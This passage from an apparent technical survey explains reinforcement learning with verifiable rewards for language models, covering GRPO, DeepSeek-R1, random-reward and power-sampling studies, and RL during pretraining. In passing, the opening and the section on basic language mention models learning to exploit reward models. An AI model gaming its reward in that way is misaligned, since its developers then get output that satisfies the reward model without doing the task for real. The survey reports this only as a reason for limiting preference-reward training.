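RL's largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. This lets a model train on millions of its own attempts without human labellers or a reward model that it might learn to exploit. Tülu 3's brief stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) barely changed its reading scores, but later models have had far more of this training. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities, and their experiments show what a base model must already be able to do before RL can help.

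### How a group of answers trains the model

Most RLVR uses GRPO, the method now common in translation. If a program gives the $G$ responses to a question rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score of response $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost £2, and the model answers it 16 times. If four responses end in £8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. The scores change with the number of right responses in the group.

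| Right answers out of 16 | Score of each right response | Score of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

A rare success has a large effect, but a question that the model always or never gets right teaches it nothing. Training then increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

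where $\rho_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a right response earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Every token in a response gets the same score. A response that reaches £8 through faulty reasoning, or that is full of spelling mistakes, is rewarded as much as a sound one. This kind of reward therefore improves a model's language only if better language leads to more right answers.

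### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO, without SFT. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses in total. It earned rewards for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and for putting its reasoning between two markers.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although this training included no examples of either.

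But the base model had probably seen this kind of reasoning before. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, which RL could then select and improve.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response, which people found hard to read. Its training rewarded only right answers, not readability. The later R1 model mixed languages less because its training also rewarded the share of words in the target language, but this reward slightly lowered its performance on reasoning tasks.

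R1 went through SFT and RL twice. Its developers tested it before and after each RL stage, which is a rare measurement of how large-scale RL affects language scores. The first RL stage rewarded reasoning and keeping to one language. The second also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

| Test | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | After second RL |
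|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Reading with counting (DROP) | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Chinese pronouns (CLUEWSC) | 92.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.8 |

The pronoun test, which measures whether a model can tell who or what a pronoun refers to, is the closest to basic understanding. The first RL stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points but left the pronoun score almost unchanged. R1-Zero, which had no SFT or preference training, scored 93.1 on pronouns, slightly higher than any of these versions. The comparison does not include the base model's score, so R1-Zero's RL may have helped, but the later training added nothing on this test.

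The second RL stage raised the score on DROP, the reading test, by 3.5 points, much more than RLVR did in Tülu 3. DROP questions often require arithmetic, so the gain may reflect better reasoning about a passage rather than better understanding of its sentences. The stage's largest gain was in chat, where the rewards included predicted preferences.

### Could the base model already find the answers?

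In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL-trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$.

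Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The model can easily lose its ability to solve the harder problem because, at the start, only 15% of groups of eight responses would contain a right answer to it. The model learns nothing from the other groups, while training on the easier problem changes how it approaches both.

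Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, they found that the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

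This is good evidence that the RL runs Yue and colleagues tested mostly made existing successes more frequent. It doesn't prove that RL can never do more, though they conclude that the RL models' reasoning remains bounded by the base model. They used only two problems to analyze whether the base model would have written the RL model's solutions.

A smaller model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$ tested. Next-token prediction had expanded what the smaller model could solve, although those solutions came from a model trained with RL.

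### Random rewards

If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might help. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

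As with constant rewards in translation, training on a limited sample can strengthen a model's existing tendencies. This Qwen model already had a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which they argued favours responses that are already likely.

Another explanation is that the model had memorized the test. It completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

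Contamination can't easily explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. The checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction, which suggests that the instruction drew out a useful way of responding, which training then reinforced. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

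Random rewards can also reinforce bad habits. Clay and colleagues trained an SFT version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores on general knowledge and instruction following collapsed as well. A gain after RL is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless training with random rewards on the same prompts fails to produce that gain.

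### Sampling as a substitute for training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement from a base model without training it. If RL only sharpens the model's distribution, choosing responses from a sharpened distribution should work too. They raised the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}.$$

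Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, sharpens one token at a time. This method sharpens whole solutions, so it takes into account where each token leads. Suppose a solution can begin with "Let" or "Since". "Let" leads to one solution with probability 0.40, while "Since" leads to two solutions with probability 0.30 each. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening the first word alone favours "Since", because $0.60^4$ is about five times $0.40^4$, but sharpening whole solutions favours "Let", because $0.40^4$ is greater than $0.30^4 + 0.30^4$.

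Computing the probability of every possible response is impossible, so Karan and Du used an approximate procedure:

1. The model writes the next block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The procedure picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The procedure accepts or rejects the new version, using the base model's probabilities for both versions and the chance of proposing each.
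4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the GRPO version on mathematics only.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 2.38 |

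Power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain in mathematics and did better than GRPO on the other two tests. However, lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's gain in mathematics, so much of the base model's apparent weakness came from randomness in choosing tokens. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) made a similar method 7 to 40 times faster.

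The result does not hold for every model and problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured gains against a stronger baseline that used a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain in three models. On the harder AIME problems, it did not consistently beat always choosing the most likely token, and it more often produced repetition or no final answer. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling improves on low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task.

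### Changing a few choices

RL changes few of a model's token choices. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four RL-trained models with their base models on the same text. In each pair, the models' top-ranked tokens differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The RL model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five, and the differences occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain.

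When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token at these positions with the RL model's, accuracy rose to exactly the RL model's level. This was almost certain to happen because both models always chose their most likely token, so using the RL model's token wherever the two differed would reproduce its answer. The rarity of these differences is therefore a more useful finding than the matching accuracy.

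Akgül and colleagues then developed ReasonMaxxer, a cheaper training method. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem from the base model and kept 50 problems that had both right and wrong solutions. Training made the tokens in right solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely at points where the model was highly uncertain. Elsewhere, a KL penalty kept the model close to the base model.

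This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% and 43.6% for two published RL versions. It cost an estimated \$4, while the RL runs cost \$200 and \$1,200. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% with it, while two RL versions scored 65.6% and 73.2%.

ReasonMaxxer trains a model on its own outputs with rewards for right answers, so it is RL as defined here, although Akgül and colleagues call it RL-free. It differs from ordinary RL mainly in using one fixed batch of outputs and training on only a few tokens. Their results show that the full RL procedure can be wasteful, but they don't show that rewards are unnecessary.

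The smaller model reached only 39.8% when trained on correct solutions alone, which amounts to next-token prediction on filtered outputs. About half the gain therefore depended on making wrong choices less likely. The "I don't know" experiments had shown a similar advantage over training on filtered examples.

### The case that RL teaches useful search

RL can still add something valuable when it changes only a few tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base version of Qwen3-4B write most of each solution, but used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 4% of the time. They compared this method with simpler changes on 120 AIME problems.

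| How the solution was written | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with RL's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

In this test, unlike Akgül and colleagues', the base model sampled freely at the other 96% of positions, so success was not guaranteed. The RL model usually began with "Alright", and copying that word gave the base model about a third of RL's gain. The RL model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse, perhaps because it interrupted good reasoning. RL seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, along with many less visible choices.

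With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of problems, the RL model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The combined system's lead over the base model could be due to chance, though its lead over the RL model is less likely to be. RL had therefore learned useful choices, but the RL model's own pass@256 did not reflect them because its outputs had become less varied.

Pass@k also makes the base model look more useful than it is, since someone still has to identify the right answer among hundreds. It is fairer to score the base model on its most common answer. Averaged over the four years of AIME problems that Zhang, Lu and colleagues used, the most common of 16 base-model answers was right 16.7% of the time, while the RL model was right 19.3% of the time on a single attempt. The 16 base-model responses also contained about eight times as many tokens as one RL response.

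A model trained with RL can search within a single response by trying an approach, detecting an error and starting again. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this as learning how to search, and reports that RL improved performance and efficiency and reduced arithmetic errors. The base model may be capable of each step, but choosing when to use each one is a separate ability.

RL combined with guidance from a teacher can also increase the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems near or beyond the base model's limit, then provides teacher guidance and uses RL to consolidate what the model learns. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show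 what RL would have achieved alone.

### Controlling what the model already knows

These disputes are hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what those models learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the training text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL to problems of different lengths and counted a solution as right only if every step was correct.

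On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL could improve pass@128 too, by up to 42 points. It did so consistently when the RL training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which was just beyond the pretraining range, but the model could sometimes solve them. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

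These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. For reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve new problems, pretraining must have left room for improvement on the task, and the training problems must be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

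Zhang, Neubig and Yue also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. RL carried the skill into a new setting if that setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not if it made up 0% or 0.1%. The 1% contained only the simplest problems, yet RL extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. However, that 1% was about 100 million tokens, so the model had already seen a lot of text in the new setting before RL.

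In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the model that initially produced the line in 3.5% of its responses learned it, and the model that started at 0.5% mostly did not. In a group of 16 responses, the 3.5% model would produce the line at least once about 43% of the time, compared with about 7% for the other model. A small difference in starting ability can therefore greatly affect whether a model learns.

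Partial credit eased this limit, most clearly on their mathematics problem. Accuracy there rose to only 10.2% with all-or-nothing rewards, but to 92.2% when another model gave credit for each of five parts of the solution. The trained model combined these parts into valid solutions that differed from the reference. Training therefore did more than make complete solutions more frequent, although the partial-credit reward also gave the model much more information about how to solve the problem.

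Qu describes three situations that call for different training. If a model can already produce complete solutions, RL can make them more frequent. If it can perform every step but rarely combines them, it may first need practice combining them. If it lacks one of the steps, it usually needs new examples before RL can help.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, turning 12345 into 42345. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on sequences of two to four steps that include both operations.

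| Supervised training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

After training on 100 combined examples, RL more than doubled pass@64, so it expanded the set of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. After 300, complete solutions were already common, and RL mainly made them more reliable. The boundaries between these cases are not exact. A Gemma model trained on the operations separately solved no test problems before RL but reached 47.6% afterward. Before RL, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which apparently gave RL enough correct answers to learn from.

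*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* gives a mathematical example of how rare successes can become more common. The task is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can solve it by keeping track one digit at a time, but learning to give the answer immediately is very hard. The training text contains many immediate answers and a few that show the steps. The paper proves that next-token prediction alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task, while adding RL lets the model learn it.

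Suppose 5% of a model's responses work through the digits and are always right, while the other 95% guess and are right half the time. Among right answers, the worked responses make up 9.5%. If the model repeatedly trains on only its right answers, the odds of a worked response double each round. After ten rounds, about 98% of responses are worked. This helps explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer even though nobody had rewarded length directly.

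### What this means for basic language

Most basic language falls into Qu's first situation, because base models already produce correct grammar in nearly every sentence. RL could still make occasional errors rarer, but so can less random sampling. In the earlier example, a model would write "is" instead of "are" after "The dogs in my bedroom" one time in four. Sampling less randomly, by raising both probabilities to the fourth power, would make "are" 81 times as likely as "is", so the error would occur about once in 82 attempts.

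Sharpening increases errors when the model prefers the wrong form. If the model gives the right form a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, the same step lowers the right form's probability to about 0.16. A reward for correct grammar could reverse this preference, because the model already produces the right form often enough for RL to reinforce it. But developers would need a reliable way to recognize the error, and training on more examples has already fixed several such weaknesses without a reward.

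RL is a poor way to teach words or constructions that were absent from pretraining. If the model almost never uses an unfamiliar verb correctly, training with an all-or-nothing reward has almost no correct uses to reinforce. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results suggest that the model first needs to see enough examples of the word in text, and that RL might then help it use the word in harder contexts.

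RL has more room to improve reading comprehension when a question requires combining several facts, as many DROP questions do. It also has room to improve writing, but a program can't check writing as easily as a sum. DeepSeek's researchers found that models can learn to exploit reward models for tasks such as writing, so they used preference rewards for only a few hundred steps.

### Agents that act over many steps

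The argument for RL is stronger when a model works as an agent, using tools or running programs and responding to the results. Small errors add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the model completes about 8% of its attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 99% increases that to about 61%. Sharpening can therefore make an agent far more useful, even if it would barely matter for a single sentence.

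An agent can also encounter information that was not in its pretraining text, such as the error message from a program it has just written. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may be one reason the RL they tested found no new ways of reasoning. Training on the agent's own actions also lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes. This is the exposure-bias argument from early translation research, applied to much longer tasks.

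These are reasons to expect more from RL, but they mainly concern planning and tool use. Long tasks also make rewards harder to earn, because complete success may require thousands of good choices. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering when it released R1, partly because checking each attempt took so long, and R1 was only slightly better than its earlier model in that area. Agents may therefore need partial credit or easier tasks before RL can help them with the hardest ones.

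## 2025 to 2026: rewards during pretraining

Since 2025, several groups have moved RL from the end of training into pretraining. Problems with checkable answers are scarce, but ordinary text contains trillions of tokens, and each one can be used to check a model's guess about what comes next. If models learned more from text through rewards than through plain prediction, there would be much stronger evidence that RL can teach language.

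### Rewarding a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turned next-token prediction into a reasoning problem. Their method, RPT, has three steps.

1. The model reads a passage up to some point and writes eight separate chains of reasoning about what comes next, each ending in a guess.
2. A guess earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops where a token stops. Otherwise it earns 0.
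3. GRPO makes the reasoning behind correct guesses more likely.

One of their passages begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The guesses "size" and "size and" would both score 1, but "and" would score 0, even though "Electric force grows with charge and shrinks with distance" is good English and correct physics. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls this kind of score a pseudo-reward, because text often has several valid continuations, unlike a mathematics problem with one answer.

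Unlike the next-token loss, RPT's reward also favours always making the single most likely guess. In the earlier example of story openings, always guessing the weather, the most common opening, earns 0.40 on average, while guessing each opening as often as people write it earns 0.30.

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained it further on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They used a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict, which probably included many that grammar alone determines. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next token in new mathematical text, at positions of increasing difficulty.

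| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

RPT beat direct prediction by 3 to 4 points, but the model wrote up to about 8,000 tokens before each guess. Since the text was mathematical, the model may have improved by working out the next number or symbol rather than by learning more English.

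The gains on knowledge tests were also modest. When the model was allowed to reason in both tests, RPT raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 68.9% to 71.1%. The paper also reports a gain of about 22 points, but this matches the gap between the trained model with reasoning and the starting model without it. Reasoning alone accounts for 20.5 of those points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the overall score rose from 36.1% to 39.0%, but the literature and arts score fell from 29.5% to 29.0%.

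*LoopRPT* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason by repeating an internal computation instead of writing their thoughts out.

### Rewarding a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the right-or-wrong score with a graded one. The model writes a thought before the next token, and the reward measures how much that thought helped it predict the token:

$$r(c) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}, c)}{\bar{\pi}(w_t \mid w_{<t})}.$$

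Here $w_t$ is the real next token, $w_{<t}$ is the text before it and $c$ is the thought. The numerator is the probability the current model gives that token when it has the thought. The denominator is the probability from $\bar{\pi}$, a slightly older copy of the model that predicts without the thought. After each training step, the copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way toward the current model's.

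Suppose a text reads "Three pens cost £2, so twelve pens cost £" and the next token is "8". The copy gives "8" a probability of 0.20, and the model generates three thoughts. RLP subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward, then multiplies the difference by $G/(G-1)$, or 1.5 for three thoughts, because the average includes that thought's own reward.

| Thought | Probability of "8" | Reward | Score in training |
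|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve is four times three, so multiply £2 by four | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| This passage is about stationery | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Twelve is nine more than three, so add £9 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −1.94 |

Training makes the first thought much more likely and the third less likely. It updates the model only through the tokens of the thoughts and uses no next-token loss. But the reward still depends on prediction, because averaged over the possible next tokens, it equals how much the thought lowers the next-token loss. An untrained model would gain almost nothing from this reward, because its probability for "8" would be about the same after any thought.

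Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and compared it with further next-token training on the same text. They then gave every version the same SFT and RLVR.

| Training | Mathematics | Science and knowledge | Mathematics, after SFT and RLVR | Science and knowledge, after SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4% | 34.5% | 34.3% | 42.4% |
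| More next-token prediction | 30.8% | 32.0% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| RLP | 31.7% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 45.7% |

In mathematics, RLP was only 1 point better than further next-token training. Its advantage in science and knowledge was nearly 8 points before the later training and 3 points after it. RLP uses much more computation per token of text, so the researchers also gave next-token training 35 times as much text to equalize the total computation. RLP still did better, averaging 43.4% against 38.0%. It also worked when the text came from ordinary web pages.

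RLP produced its largest gain in a 12-billion-parameter model, raising its average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After SFT and RLVR, the model's lead over the version without RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. On MMLU, RLP raised the score from 54.1% to 78.8%, but ordinary post-training alone raised it to 73.6%. Later training could therefore also provide much of what RLP added, probably the habit of reasoning before answering.

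The main results for both methods cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, and include no tests of grammar, reading comprehension or writing. They show that rewards can help a model use text to practise reasoning, but give no evidence that rewards improve basic language skills.

### RL on early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, kept ordinary RL and ordinary pretraining, and asked how early RL starts to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint in four ways:

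- RL alone, with a reward for the right final answer and a small one for correct formatting
- SFT on one worked solution per problem
- SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- SFT followed by RL on the same problems

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone beat SFT on single solutions at pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by RL. SFT on all 23 solutions did better than RL at pass@8 and pass@32, so a varied set of good examples could still teach the model things it did not find by itself.

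The 18% comes from a successful run. With other random seeds, some runs that started from checkpoints trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed to improve. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful one, but on new problems the model received little reward beyond that for formatting.

The tests before and after RL also used different prompts. Bansal and colleagues gave the trained models no worked examples but gave the base checkpoints eight, the number they had found produced the best base scores. Even so, a model this weak may not pick up the answer format reliably from examples, so some of the 16-point gain could come from RL teaching it how to present an answer.

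RL first worked here after four billion tokens of pretraining, which is early for learning mathematics but late for learning grammar. The small GPT-2 that scored 74.8% on BLiMP had trained on only 100 million tokens, a fortieth as many. Next-token prediction had probably taught the model most of its grammar by then.

Bansal and colleagues also tested for side effects on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points. RL on mathematics left it about the same, so it avoided this damage but brought no general improvement. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of the RL runs, and only RL had a KL penalty.

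Their results also bear on the dispute over whether RL merely sharpens a model's existing abilities. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL started directly from a base checkpoint. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, which is the usual sign of sharpening. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving little for it to discover during RL.

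However, 32 attempts are too few to show that RL created a new ability, since Yue and colleagues found that base models sometimes needed hundreds to match their RL-trained versions. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

RL alone was less effective on harder competition problems, where SFT followed by RL outperformed it throughout pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher before RL but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased RL's gains substantially, so pretraining data mattered more than model size.

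With single solutions, Bansal and colleagues got their best pass@32 by averaging the RL and SFT updates at every step. This also preserved the general scores, though pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. Ouyang and colleagues had also used next-token training alongside RL to protect InstructGPT's language scores.

### Dividing computation between prediction and rewards

If RL can start early, developers have to decide when to stop pretraining. Testing many combinations of pretraining and RL on large language models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 if it played every move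 of the solution correctly, and 0 otherwise.

With a small compute budget, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best. As the budget grew, the best share for RL increased, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Models with a lower next-token loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. RL on weakly pretrained models brought only limited gains.

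These shares apply to solving the puzzle on the first attempt. RL added little to the larger models' pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and extra pretraining was often a better use of computation. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

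Chess is much simpler than language. The chess models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each puzzle had a single best move at every step. Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship between pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model, but they tested it only on mathematics. Their percentages therefore don't show how much RL would help with grammar or reading.

### Could rewards teach language from nothing?

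None of these experiments started RL from an untrained language model. RPT began with a model already trained to reason, RLP with base models, and Bansal and colleagues with a model trained on at least 4 billion tokens. The chess models were also trained on human games first. These results therefore do not contradict those of Ranzato and colleagues, who in 2015 could not get reward training to converge from random parameters.

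AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess without human games by playing against itself. Even random chess games sometimes end in checkmate, so an untrained system gets some wins and losses to learn from. Shen and colleagues consider this approach impractical for language models at present, because they have far more possible outputs and a random one almost never earns a reward. Even if 50 of 50,000 possible tokens were acceptable at each position, a random ten-token sentence would be acceptable only once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

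Counting bits of information shows how large the gap is. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised training provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while RL provides about one bit per response. More precisely, if a response succeeds with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use the same measure, and point out that the text of the responses adds no useful information without the rewards, because the model wrote it. For next-token prediction, a token's surprisal gives a comparable rough figure. The table applies these measures to an example of 1,000 tokens.

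| Training signal | Information per example |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, untrained model choosing among 50,000 tokens | About 15,600 bits |
| Next-token prediction, model that typically gives the real token a probability of 1/8 | About 3,000 bits |
| Reward, success half the time | 1 bit |
| Reward, success 1% of the time | 0.08 bits |
| Reward, success once in a million attempts | 0.00002 bits |

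A reward gives a model the least information when the model knows the least and has the most to learn. Thinking Machines estimated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero got a total of 5.3 million bits from the rewards for its 5.3 million responses. A small GPT-2 learned most of what BLiMP measures from 100 million tokens, which at 3 bits per token contain about 300 million bits, more than 50 times as many.

These counts are upper limits on what a model can learn, and they treat all information as equally useful. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL succeeds because its few bits all concern the task, whereas most of the information in next-token training is irrelevant to it. For example, a correct solution may use "so" or "therefore", and next-token training makes the model learn which one the writer chose. The essay concludes that RL can make a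 small, precise change to a capable model but can't teach a model a language from scratch.

Morris and colleagues tested how small that change can be. They used RL to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. In a second set of experiments, with a baseline taken from other researchers, the same model scored 88.2% before RL and 91.8% after, so the gain may be much smaller than 15 points. Because 26 bytes can't contain much mathematics, let alone a language, the change must have worked by redirecting abilities that the model already had.

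### When a reward becomes prediction

More frequent rewards would provide more information, but that information needs a source. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes this point about programming. A reward for passing tests indicates whether a finished program passed, but not which step should change. Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but then they have to design the guidance that example programs already contain.

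For ordinary language, the most plentiful source of guidance at every word is human text. Rewarding a model for each real next token brings training back to next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues had shown that the two are identical if the real token earns $1/p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and every other token earns 0. They then varied the reward for the real token:

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^\beta}.$$

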